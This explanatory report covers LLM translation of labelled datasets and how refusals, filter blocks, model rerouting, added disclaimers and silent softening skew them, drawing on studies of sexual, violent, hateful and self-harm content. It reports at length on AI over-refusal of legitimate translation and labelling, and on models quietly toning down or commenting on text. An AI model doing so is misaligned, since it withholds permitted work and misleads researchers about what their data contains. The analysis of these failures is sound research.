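# Why large language models refuse to translate some content, and how refusals skew translated datasets

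## How a labelled dataset is translated with a language model, and where refusals enter

A labelled dataset is a collection of texts in which each text has a category, such as "spam" or "not spam", "hateful" or "not hateful", or one of four grades of depression. Usually a person has read each text and chosen its category. Researchers use these datasets to train and test classifiers, which are programs that assign categories to new texts. Labelled data is plentiful in English but scarce in most other languages. Labelling a new dataset in Hindi or Finnish is expensive, so researchers often translate an existing English one.

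Many people who translate labelled datasets now use a large language model (LLM), a general text-generating system such as GPT or Llama that takes instructions in ordinary language. The model translates most texts but refuses some, mostly sexual, violent, hateful or drug-related ones, which leaves the dataset without translations for those texts.

### What the translations are for

Suppose somebody wants to find hateful posts in Finnish but has labelled posts only in English. One option is to translate the English posts into Finnish, keep their labels, and train a Finnish classifier on them. Researchers call this translate-train. The other option, translate-test, is to use an English classifier and translate each incoming Finnish post into English before classifying it.

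*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested the second route on toxic-language datasets in 17 languages. In 13 of 16 languages, the best pairing of a translator with an English classifier beat the best ready-made classifier not trained on the same kind of data. Where a classifier trained on matching data existed, translation beat it in three of seven languages. The study lists refusal as a key risk, because a post that the model declines to translate never reaches the classifier.

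Researchers also translate datasets to test models. In *Building Multilingual Datasets for Predicting Mental Health Severity through LLMs*, Skianis, Doğruöz and Pavlopoulos (2024) had LLMs translate two English collections of social media posts into six languages. One collection had 3,553 posts graded for depression, and the other had 500 graded for suicide risk. They then asked the models to grade the posts in each language and compared the results with the original English labels. If a model refused to translate a post, the test would lose that post, which is quite possibly one of the harder ones to grade.

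### The pipeline

Translation starts with a source item, which consists of a text, its label, and usually an identifier and some notes. For example, a sample record from *IndicGuard* (2026), a safety dataset in Indian languages, contains an ID, a user's message, the label "unsafe", the rule that the message violates (here, on controlled substances), a note that a human assigned the label, and the language.

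Researchers then tell the model how to translate. *CREST* (2025), a project on multilingual safety filters, instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate every sentence in a batch "without skipping or merging any" and to preserve meaning and tone. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3.1 405B leave code, web addresses and tables untouched, and gave it each text whole to keep the translation coherent. Skianis and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, to zero so that a second run would give the same result.

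Refusals enter at the third step, when the model returns its output. The output is plain text, with nothing to mark it as a translation rather than an apology or a remark about the source, so a careful pipeline has to sort the outputs. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, used a script to extract the translations from wordy responses and identify the refusals.

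A person or an automated system then checks the quality of the translations. Paul and colleagues used a second language model to score each translation for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and kept only items with full marks on all five. That cut their LLM-translated training set from 200,000 items to 100,000. A filter this strict would presumably also remove refusals, since they don't convey the meaning of the source text. But the refusals would be mixed in with tens of thousands of ordinary rejects, and unless the team records why each item failed, nobody will know how many there were. By contrast, Skianis and colleagues had no expert or native speaker check their translations, which they list as a limitation.

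Finally, the program copies the old label onto the new text, without anyone reading the Finnish post to decide again whether it is hateful. This saves the work of relabelling but creates much of the method's risk, because it assumes that the translation kept whatever earned the label. That assumption is somewhat unreliable even for faithful translations. *Translate, then Detect* warns that slurs and taboos often lack direct equivalents, and that what counts as toxic varies between cultures. When a refusal goes unnoticed, the assumption is simply false. The dataset gains a polite apology labelled "hateful", and a classifier trained on enough of these could learn that apologies are hateful.

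### Two kinds of translator

A conventional translation system learns from pairs of sentences to produce a translation for any input. The standard example in research is NLLB (No Language Left Behind), Meta's system for 200 languages. Such a system isn't trained to refuse requests, so it translates difficult input poorly and keeps offensive content offensive. GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, written when translation with LLMs was still new, reports from experience with news articles that the older systems attempted everything, sometimes producing near-gibberish, while LLMs routinely refused to translate mainstream stories.

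An LLM translator is a general model instructed to translate. The same model answers questions and writes code, and its developers have trained it to decline certain requests. The next section explains why this training also leads it to refuse translations. Paul and colleagues found that LLMs often refused to translate the unsafe texts in their data, about 5% of the total, while Google Cloud Translation typically translated them. They considered the difference large enough to plan for.

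Whether a model refuses to translate depends more on how its developers trained it than on what type of model it is. Nishimwe and colleagues compared how models translated social media posts in English and French. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B declined up to 3% of requests under a plain instruction, and up to 8% when they added detailed style guidelines, which always included keeping the profanity. Some of the requests it declined were inoffensive fragments, such as a lone hashtag. Tower, which also descends from a Llama model but was fine-tuned for translation, did not show this behaviour.

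Product names no longer reliably show which kind of translator was used. Google's cloud service offers both a conventional neural model and a "Translation LLM" built on Gemini, its general model. According to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*, Google also began using Gemini in the consumer Google Translate app on December 12, 2025, for idioms, local expressions and slang, at first in the United States and India and between English and nearly 20 languages. Because "We used Google Translate" no longer identifies the system, a researcher who wants the conventional model should select it by its identifier, general/nmt, and report having done so. Below, "Google Translate" means that model when used as an example of a conventional system.

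Despite the refusals, people use LLMs mainly because they translate well. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports rankings from WMT, the main annual competition in machine translation. Strong general models such as GPT 5.5 ranked near the top for many language pairs, and small open models ranked near the bottom. The judge was itself an LLM, and it placed human translations written from scratch in the middle, so the exact order deserves some caution. Google's *Translation LLM (TLLM) model* likewise reports that TLLM scores significantly better on difficult text than other translation models.

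LLMs can also follow instructions about how to translate. Nishimwe and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 guidelines for treating slang, hashtags and swearing, which isn't possible with NLLB. On one dataset, the guidelines raised its score by about nine points on COMET, a standard quality measure that they report out of 100. Most of the gain came from usernames that the model had been dropping. LLMs are cheap, too. Skianis and colleagues paid less than $30 for all their GPT-3.5 experiments, including both translation and grading.

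Translation quality is not always a reason to choose a general LLM. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026) presents specialised translation models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that matched or beat a general LLM of 70 billion. Its systems cover more than 1,600 languages, and for many of these, general models could interpret text to some extent but could not write it reliably. A general LLM may therefore not give the best translation into a language with few speakers, though it may well do so for French.

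### What can come back

An LLM translator told to translate the invented post "My neighbour is a damn idiot and his parties are killing me" into French could produce any of these results.

| Outcome | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|
| Faithful translation | "Mon voisin est un foutu crétin et ses fêtes me tuent." |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't translate insults aimed at a person." |
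| Block | An error notice: a safety filter stopped the request. No translation. |
| Empty output | A blank cell, with no reason given. |
| Disclaimer | The faithful translation, then "Note: this message contains offensive language." |
| Softened translation | "Mon voisin est pénible et ses fêtes me fatiguent." (My neighbour is tiresome and his parties wear me out.) |

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request because of its content, while a block occurs when a separate filter run by the provider stops the request or the output. Providers do not use these terms consistently. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, while an intervention by a filter, which this report calls a block, arrives with the stop reason "refusal". In a batch job, Anthropic returns a blocked item as "succeeded", so a researcher who looks only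 for errors will miss it.

Under Google's *Safety settings* for the Gemini API, a blocked request returns an error and no content. The adjustable filters are off by default on recent models, but some protections, such as those against endangering children, are always on. On Vertex AI, its platform for businesses, Google leaves the content field of a blocked response unset, so a script that reads only that field will record a blank.

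An empty response therefore often means the translation was blocked, though a dropped connection can also cause one. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested two older LLMs on a standard set of sentences in five European languages and got 109 empty responses from GPT-3.5 (0.55%) and 23 from Google's PaLM-2 (0.12%). The researchers reviewed all of these cases, and every one touched on a sensitive subject.

Disclaimers and softened translations are harder to classify as failures, because the model did return a translation. A disclaimer at the end is easy to cut off. The GDELT Project described a worse form, in which the model worked its comment into the body of the text, so that its claim that a Russian government statement was false appeared to be part of the statement. Softening is even harder to detect. Nishimwe and colleagues cite a French post that complained in vulgar terms about being woken up, which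 Gemma 2 translated as "a rough awakening". If the original post had a label such as "offensive", that label would be wrong for the translation.

Below, "untranslated" covers refusals, blocks and the blanks that blocks leave behind. Softened translations and disclaimers count separately.

### The invented dataset

A minority class is a label that few items in a dataset have. In the depression data that Skianis and colleagues translated, 2,587 of the 3,553 posts are labelled "minimum" and only 282, about 8%, are labelled "severe". Researchers often care most about the rare label. A parallel corpus is a dataset that has every item in every language it covers. *IndicGuard*, for instance, has 33,416 entries in each of its languages. One refusal in one language leaves an item incomplete.

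The following dataset is invented. It consists of 10,000 English forum posts, of which 500 carry the label "hateful" (the minority class) and 9,500 the label "not hateful" (the majority class). A researcher sends all of them to an LLM translator, to be put into one other language, and gets these results:

| Class | Posts | Untranslated | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 500 | 100 | 20% |
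| Not hateful | 9,500 | 38 | 0.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 138 | 1.38% |

The overall share of 1.38% lies between what *MultiSlav* measured for GPT-3.5 and the 3% that Nishimwe and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 under a plain instruction. The 20% and 0.4% rates for the two classes are assumptions rather than measurements, rounded to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. A real dataset could show a much smaller gap between its classes, or a larger one.

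## Why a model declines to translate

The 138 untranslated posts in the invented dataset may have failed for different reasons. The model may have declined a post because of its training, or a separate filter may have blocked it. Some providers can also pass flagged text to a different model, in which case the post comes back translated by a model the researcher didn't choose. The cause matters because a researcher can adjust some filters but can't change the model's training.

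### How safety training spills over

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers fine-tune it, or train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Many of the safety examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from one such dataset, by Bianchi and colleagues, and found that most of the refusals open by declining and then give a reason.

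This training works, but it also causes over-refusal, in which a model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), models fine-tuned on pairs of this kind became much safer, with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B withstanding more than 90% of harmful prompts. But the fine-tuned models also rejected over 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

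The paper attributes the side effect to how models learn. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the model more likely to refuse a particular harmful prompt. The model uses the same weights for every other prompt, so the adjustment affects those too. The size of the effect on another prompt depends on how similarly the model processes the two prompts at that point in training, which the paper writes as K^t. If a harmless prompt is close to a harmful one by this measure, learning to refuse the harmful one also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless one.

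The similarity can lie in innocent wording. For example, a training set might pair the request "Write a note telling my neighbour that I'll burn his house down" with a refusal. Without the threat, the request reads "Write a note telling my neighbour that". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls such leftover phrases refusal triggers, because the model learns to associate them with refusing too. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it refused were closer to these triggers than the harmless requests it accepted.

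A list of rude words predicts refusals poorly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from people defending computer systems against attacks. LLMs refused 34.3% of the requests to analyse malware and none of the requests to analyse logs. Explicit keywords predicted these refusals little better than chance, while embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, predicted them well. The paper does not establish exactly what the models react to, but closeness to harmful training examples is one possibility.

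These experiments used ordinary requests, not translation requests. But a translation request contains the whole source text, so a request to translate a threat looks a lot like the threats in the training examples. Training examples that simply pair a harmful request with a refusal don't teach the model to treat the same words differently when someone else wrote them and the user only wants them in French. This is probably the main reason refusals carry over to translation.

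### What happens inside the model

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested translation directly in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to perform different tasks, such as translating a sentence into Hindi or labelling each word's part of speech, on texts ranging from harmless sentences to outright harmful instructions. They counted a refusal of a legitimate task as an error regardless of the text it contained. The table shows the rates for five of the tasks.

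| Task | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 18 of 49 | 36.7% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 13 of 47 | 27.7% |
| Picking out keywords | 155 of 645 | 24.0% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 3 of 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffling the words | 1 of 186 | 0.5% |

The model refused translation more often than any other legitimate task. It almost never refused to shuffle the words of a sentence, even though the shuffled output repeats every word. Offensive words alone evidently don't cause a refusal, and the requested task matters a great deal.

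The 36.7% comes from only 49 texts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 25% and 51%. Maskey and colleagues also chose many of the texts because they were sensitive, so the rate should be far lower for an ordinary dataset. Nishimwe and colleagues saw the same model decline at most 3% of social media posts when given a plain instruction.

Maskey and colleagues then looked at the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. By the sixth layer, a simple classifier could use them to identify the prompt's task with 99% accuracy. By the twelfth, the prompts formed clear clusters by task. The translation prompts that the model refused lay inside the translation cluster, close to those it carried out. Refusals of harmful requests had much the same internal pattern whatever the request, while the pattern for refusals of legitimate tasks varied by task.

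So the model seems to process the request as a translation, not as a request for harmful help, and still refuse it. If that is right, a model's refusal rate on ordinary questions poorly predicts how often it will refuse to translate. However, the evidence comes from small models. The two kinds of refusal overlap even in Llama, and the contrast between them was much weaker in the other two models Maskey and colleagues examined, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

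### Filters around the model

Blocks, by contrast, come from the provider's filters. In its Azure service, Microsoft runs both the prompt and the model's response through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filters can therefore block a hateful post either as the source text or as the finished translation. As of mid-2025, Microsoft had trained and tested these classifiers on only a few languages, such as English, German and Japanese, so they may be less reliable on a translation into Finnish.

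Google's filters for Gemini give a text two scores in each of four categories. The probability score expresses how confident the filter is that the text is harmful, and the severity score how serious the harm would be. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate an 18th-century memoir in which Osman Agha, an Ottoman, describes his 11 years of captivity in Austria. The paper prints the ratings for a single prompt, rounded here to two decimals:

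| | Hate speech | Dangerous content | Harassment | Sexually explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Negligible (0.45) | Negligible (0.29) | Negligible (0.46) | Medium (0.77) |
| Severity | Low (0.38) | Low (0.22) | Low (0.21) | High (0.82) |
| Blocked | No | No | No | Yes |

The labels don't quite match everyday usage, since a probability score of 0.46 counts as negligible. Whether the filter blocks a text depends on the threshold. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists settings that block ratings of low and above, medium and above, or high only. The medium setting would block this prompt for its sexual content alone. At the strictest setting, the low severity ratings would be enough to block it in all four categories. The most lenient setting would still block it if the filter considered severity, but not if it used probability alone.

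In the memoir, severity and confidence scores usually rose and fell together, but a text with low severity could still be blocked. One sentence describes Austrian officers shooting some of their own troops, who were robbing and murdering Muslims. The filter rated it low in severity for both hate speech and harassment, but its confidence in both ratings was above 60%, so it blocked the sentence.

Filters can also misclassify text that the model can translate correctly. In another sentence, Osman Agha's captor beats him and sends him to a blacksmith's workshop, a *temürcü kerhânesi*, for a pair of shackles. In modern Turkish, *kerhâne* means a brothel. This was the only sentence that the filter flagged in all four categories, and Tekgürler attributes the sexual content rating to that word. With the adjustable filters off, Gemini correctly translated it as "forge".

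Even then, some text stayed blocked. One passage contained sexual content and gave a girl's age as fifteen, and Tekgürler concluded that it had triggered deeper settings that users can't change. Gemini also failed to translate a test sentence in which a 15-year-old girl reports that someone sexually assaulted her, apparently because of a protection against sexual content involving children.

Gemini left 23% of the Ottoman sentences untranslated with its filters at their then-default settings. The adjustable filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash, so researchers using newer Gemini models should see fewer blocks unless someone has turned the filters back on.

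A block may come from the translation tool's prompt rather than from the text in the dataset. Drupal's *Default prompt flagged with content violation*, a bug report from a web publishing project, describes a translation tool that failed when it used a GPT model through Azure. The tool's standard prompt told the model to discard any later text meant to trick it, and this sentence triggered Azure's filter. The translation worked once the user removed that sentence.

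### When another model does the translating

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened with 500 questions like those people type into a search engine. The filter sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus, and another 21 answers broke off midway. Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected, but that figure covered all uses and counted sessions rather than individual questions.

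Cancer questions were the most likely to go to Opus, at 32 of 36. Small differences in wording could matter. "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" went to Opus, while Fable itself answered the same question about high blood pressure. Adiniaev and colleagues also put the 500 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95. Only 25 of those were among the 243 that Fable's filter had flagged, so it is hard to predict from one provider's refusals which texts another will stop.

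The study covers a four-day deployment that Anthropic has since changed, and it didn't involve translation. Still, a filter that reacts to medical vocabulary would presumably also react to a request to translate a health question. A dataset of hateful posts should be less affected, because hate isn't one of the topics that make Fable switch models.

Anthropic still reroutes some requests to Fable 5.2. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 and requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also uses automatic switching for Opus 5 and 5.5. In the apps, a Fable conversation stays on Opus after a switch until the user changes it back. Someone who pastes posts into one long conversation could therefore get the first ten translations from Fable and the next fifty from Opus. The filters also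 check everything the model reads, so a post from earlier in the conversation can cause a switch even when the new one is harmless.

Through the API, the interface that programs use, the switch happens only if the researcher has turned it on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response then names the model that produced it. A careful researcher would store that name with each translation, because reconstructing it later can be tedious. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from June 2026, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so people who tested Fable 5 on benchmarks had to search the logs to find out which answers were from Opus.

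Using two models to translate one dataset can mislead a classifier trained on it, even if both models translate well. Suppose that a second model translated the 138 posts in the invented dataset that the first did not. Of those, 100 (72%) are hateful, compared with 400 (4%) of the 9,862 that the first model translated. If the second model's translations have a recognisable feature, such as a word it uses unusually often or a different way of writing quotation marks, a classifier could learn to treat that feature as a sign of hate. It would then do well on this dataset but badly on real posts.

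### Should a model translate harmful text?

One argument for caution is that translation can make dangerous information usable, such as instructions for building a weapon that the reader couldn't otherwise understand. The model also has no access to the user's intentions. A researcher who needs a threat translated for a dataset might type the same request as a man who wants to send that threat to his Finnish ex-wife.

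The study by Maskey and colleagues unintentionally gives some support to the case for refusing. They accept that a model may reasonably refuse to continue a text or draft a message from it, because the output can repeat harmful content. They class translation with tasks whose output is limited, such as labelling parts of speech, but a translation repeats the entire text in another language. By their own reasoning, some of the 18 refused translations might have been defensible, depending on what the texts contained.

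The argument for faithful translation draws on the philosophical distinction between using words and mentioning them. Somebody who shouts an insult uses it, while a witness who repeats it in court only mentions it. Tekgürler concedes that whether translating counts as mentioning is debatable, but argues that the two are at least similar, and that "translation and chat are not equivalent tasks". A court hearing testimony about an assault needs a faithful translation, and so does a historian. In the memoir, one man accuses another of violating a young woman, and the filter rated the accusation as highly severe sexual content.

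Newsrooms have the same need. GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* reports that LLMs refuse articles about discrimination, indigenous peoples and non-Western religions far more often than other news. It gives no figures, but if the observation is right, refusals meant to protect minorities remove their complaints from the translated news. Content moderators also need to know what a post says before deciding whether to take it down.

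Translation researchers treat a change in offensiveness as a serious fault. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) uses a classification of critical errors that includes "deviation in toxicity", which covers both toxicity that a translation adds and toxicity that it loses. The study measured only added toxicity. When Meta's NLLB, a conventional translation system that doesn't refuse, translated English sentences into 164 languages, it added toxic words to between 0% and 5% of the sentences, depending on the language.

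The use–mention distinction is a good answer to worries about offensive words, because a researcher who has a slur translated for a dataset already has the slur and isn't aiming it at anyone. It does little to resolve worries about dangerous information, since instructions for a weapon work just as well when quoted. Datasets for detecting hate speech or depression presumably contain a lot of offensive or distressing text and few working instructions, so the case for translating them is strong.

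The man with the threat is a harder case, because he means to use the translation. Refusing him achieves little if a conventional system will translate the threat anyway. The caution argument is somewhat stronger when the source is slangy or garbled and the conventional system translates it badly, since the LLM then gives him something he couldn't easily get elsewhere. The same is true of garbled dangerous instructions, which a capable model might repair while translating.

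### What providers allow

OpenAI's published rules mostly favour faithful translation. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to translate, summarise or classify text that the user supplies, even if they would normally have to withhold such content. It reasoned that the user already has the text, that many other tools can translate it, and that moderation and annotation are legitimate uses. For example, if a user asks how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German, the model should translate the question, and refusing would break the rules.

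The exception does not allow the model to add harmful details, fill in missing parts or correct garbled instructions for doing harm. The user must supply the text itself, not just a link or a title. The exception does not cover sexual content involving minors, but it generally covers hateful and violent text. OpenAI also reserves the right to block requests at the system level, so a filter may still stop a post that the model is allowed to translate.

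On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar". The translation rule has therefore probably survived in substance, but researchers citing it should check the current wording.

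Google and Anthropic handle this differently. Tekgürler noted in 2025 that Google used translation as a standard example of what Gemini can do but didn't explain how its safety settings should treat translations. Google has since turned the adjustable filters off by default, which removed much of the conflict. Anthropic defines the limits for its Fable models mainly by topic. It warns on its help page that the filters are intentionally broad and will catch some harmless requests. The filters also check files and search results, which are often other people's words.

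Models also don't always follow their written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Those scores cover everything from tone to honesty and don't show how often the models wrongly refuse to translate. But if an OpenAI model declines to translate a hateful post for a dataset, it is probably breaking OpenAI's rules.

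## Which texts get refused

Models are most likely to refuse to translate sexual text, especially when it mentions a minor. Graphic violence is probably next. Refusal rates for hateful text vary greatly between models and datasets. Models seem to translate texts about drugs or self-harm more often than the subjects would suggest. Slang alone causes few refusals, but models often mistranslate it.

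Few researchers have counted refused translations by topic, so part of the evidence for this ranking comes from other tasks, such as labelling or rephrasing posts. The same model can refuse one task far more often than another, so those figures show which topics are risky but not how many translations a dataset builder should expect to lose.

### The models of 2024

The broadest comparison of refused translations, *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined what eight general LLMs produced for the WMT 2024 translation competition. Three were proprietary (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4) and five were open (Llama 3 70B, Aya 23, Command R+, Mistral Large and Phi-3 Medium). The source texts were news, literature, speech and social media posts, translated in eight language pairs, with targets from German to Hindi.

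Briakou and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro search the outputs for anything other than a plain translation, such as a refusal, a choice of several translations or an added comment. When they checked its findings by hand, about 90% were correct. Refusals were the most common departure, triggered mainly by potentially harmful content, possible copyright, and input that wasn't ordinary language.

Claude was the most sensitive of the models to safety and copyright. For example, it refused to translate a line of dialogue about alarms into German because the line might be a quotation or a song lyric. Gemini and Mistral Large mostly refused web addresses, emojis and code. Gemini responded to an empty piece of HTML by explaining in Japanese that it couldn't translate code. GPT-4 and Aya 23 refused almost nothing.

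Of all the refusals, 68% concerned social media posts, 18% speech, 11% literary text and 3% news. These are shares of refusals, not refusal rates. In Czech, the worst case, about 13% of the source segments drew a refusal or a comment from at least one of the eight models, and in German only 5% did, so the refusal rate of a single model was probably much lower. Social media posts also contain more links and hashtags than news articles, so offensive content doesn't explain the whole gap between them.

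Refusals and comments distorted the rankings too. On an automatic measure of translation errors, Gemini was in the top group for two of the eight languages. Once Briakou and colleagues removed every segment that had drawn a refusal or a comment from any model, it was in the top group for six. Removing them also changed the order of the models in every language except Chinese.

Human judges' scores for German showed a similar pattern. Excluding those segments lowered Gemini's error score from 2.20 to 1.36 and Claude's from 2.28 to 1.56, moving both into the top group. The score for GPT-4, which rarely refused, barely changed (1.58 to 1.59). The judges had recorded the unusual outputs under several kinds of error, mainly addition, omission and non-translation, with penalties of 5 to 25 points.

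Comments were slightly more common than refusals in Gemini's outputs, so refusals explain only part of its jump. Still, a translator's low overall score can mean either poor translations or good translations with gaps.

### A memoir of war and captivity

Tekgürler found far more gaps in Osman Agha's memoir, which Gemini 1.5 Pro translated one sentence at a time. On the first attempt, the model left 208 of the 755 Ottoman sentences untranslated. It translated 34 of those on a second attempt, leaving 174, or 23% of the total.

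Tekgürler also had Gemini translate a published German version of the memoir into English, to test whether the rarity of Ottoman Turkish was causing the refusals. After two attempts, Gemini still had not translated 328 of 1,699 sentences (19%). Gemini handles German well, so the memoir's content was evidently the main cause. The paper's abstract gives a range of 14% to 23%, but none of its counts produces 14%, so 19% and 23% are the better figures to cite.

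The filter often blocked a sentence for several categories at once. In the table, "all" counts every sentence blocked at least partly for that category, and "alone" counts those blocked only for that category. The German columns leave out one sentence that came back empty without any rating.

| Category | Ottoman, all | Ottoman, alone | German, all | German, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 130 | 46 | 184 | 69 |
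| Hate speech | 58 | 0 | 74 | 7 |
| Sexually explicit | 50 | 36 | 138 | 110 |
| Dangerous content | 41 | 6 | 79 | 19 |

When the filter blocked a sentence for sexual content, that was usually the only category it flagged, whereas it almost always flagged hate speech together with harassment. The filter had no category for violence, so it seems to have flagged accounts of fighting and beatings mainly as harassment, hate speech and dangerous content.

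Gemini's reasons for blocking sentences varied with the plot. Sentences blocked for hate speech, dangerous content and harassment together were most common near the beginning, when Osman Agha is captured, and near the end, when he flees across Austria in disguise. Blocks for sexual content clustered where he grows close to an Austrian noblewoman after her husband's death. Blocks for harassment, with or without hate speech, occurred throughout. Somebody reading only Gemini's translation would therefore miss a disproportionate part of the love story.

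### Sexual content

Sexual content ranks near the top in nearly every study that breaks refusals down by topic, and refusals are much more likely when it involves a minor. Gemini translated the memoir's passage about the fifteen-year-old girl once Tekgürler changed her age to twenty.

Newer models seem to refuse similar content. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite 17,495 tweets by African Americans in standard American English. The filter blocked ten, mostly for sexual content that mentioned minors or for violent insults.

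*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gives rates for several topics, though for scoring content rather than translating it. Gemini's filter blocked about 1.1% of the TikTok material overall. Among items that the researchers had found by searching for a particular topic, it blocked these shares:

| Topic of the search | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Nudity and body exposure | about 4.8% |
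| Sexually suggestive content | about 2.6% |
| Shocking and graphic content | about 0.7% |
| Disordered eating and body image | about 0.5% |
| Dangerous challenges; gambling; alcohol, tobacco and drugs | none or almost none |

These rates come from only 23 blocks, so the order of the topics is more reliable than the percentages. The material also included images and video, which a filter may treat differently from text.

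Datasets about child abuse or grooming probably face the highest risk of refusal, because they deliberately include text that places minors in a sexual context, even though they are meant to protect children. For sexual text about adults, the risk depends more on the provider and its settings.

### Violence

Providers disagree more about violence than about sexual content. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) asked models to predict how pictures would make people feel. GPT-4.1 blocked only sexually explicit pictures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked pictures of mutilated bodies, accident victims and predators eating their prey. If the providers filter text the way they filter pictures, a dataset of violent posts would have more gaps when translated with Gemini than with GPT.

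Whether a model refuses a text may depend more on how graphic it is than on its subject. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used LLMs to label themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence, most of whom gave detailed, personal accounts. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The most common reason in the refusals was that a survivor's description was too graphic, and some replies treated the description as promoting or glorifying violence.

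News also covers many shootings and wars, yet it made up only 3% of the refusals that Briakou and colleagues found. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different tasks and models, but they suggest that dataset builders should worry more about refusals of first-person testimony than of crime reports.

### Hate and slurs

Refusal rates for hateful text can vary greatly between datasets, even with the same model and task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine LLMs to rewrite hateful or offensive posts without the offence. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the posts in the ParaDetox dataset, the lowest rate of any model, but 32.5% of those in HateXplain, the highest.

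The paper's explanation is that HateXplain has far more terms for ethnic, religious and other social groups, which may lead models to overestimate how harmful a post is. If so, the number of posts that name a group would predict refusals better than the number of posts that swear. Dataset builders can count the posts that name a group before translating.

Slurs don't always cause a refusal. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 sentences from the web that contained any of 599 mostly offensive or slangy expressions from specialised dictionaries, then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each sentence three times. It refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests (0.33%).

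GPT-4o mini softened many of the sentences it paraphrased. Ten linguists rated a sample on a four-step scale (polite, informal, derogatory and taboo) without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. Taboo sentences dropped by 1.7 steps on average, and derogatory ones by about 0.9. In one example, the model replaced a slur for a gay man with "individual".

Paraphrasing leaves more room for softening than translation does, but Nishimwe and colleagues saw Gemma 2 soften profanity in translations too. A low refusal rate on hateful posts therefore doesn't show that the translations are still hateful.

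A single slur can make some models refuse a text. In interviews with firearm survivors, the n-word almost guaranteed a refusal, although the speakers weren't using it as an insult. Hate speech datasets usually need such examples, because a classifier has to learn that the same word can be hostile in one post and friendly in another.

### Drugs and self-harm

The evidence on drugs is thin. *MultiSlav* reports that GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 left some Flores-101 sentences blank, including some about drugs. But Gemini blocked almost none of the content that the TikTok researchers found by searching for alcohol, tobacco and drugs. Medical texts are sometimes refused too: gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, occasionally refused to translate medical abstracts for *CAT-Translate* (2026).

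The best direct evidence on self-harm comes from Korea. For *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, Park, Baik and colleagues (2026) collected 452 online posts, had medical experts grade how harmful each would be to readers, and then used GPT-4 to translate the posts into English. GPT-4 refused two (0.4%). One asked for help with suicide or self-harm, and the other was sexually explicit.

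Mistranslation was a much bigger problem. Park and colleagues examined the 111 posts with the two most serious grades and found 30 errors in suicide-related expressions. Fifteen involved names of drugs or other substances, 12 abbreviations and three slang. People often abbreviate or disguise these words to get past moderators, and GPT-4 didn't always recognise them. It translated an abbreviation in a post seeking a suicide partner as "delivery and sales", and a term for a form of self-harm as "blood donation".

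Some of these errors removed the information that made a post illegal. For example, one post was illegal because it offered zolpidem, a prescription drug, for sale, but the translation advertised a "SleepingPill". When Park and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify the posts, it found 62% of the illegal ones in Korean but only 32% in the English translation.

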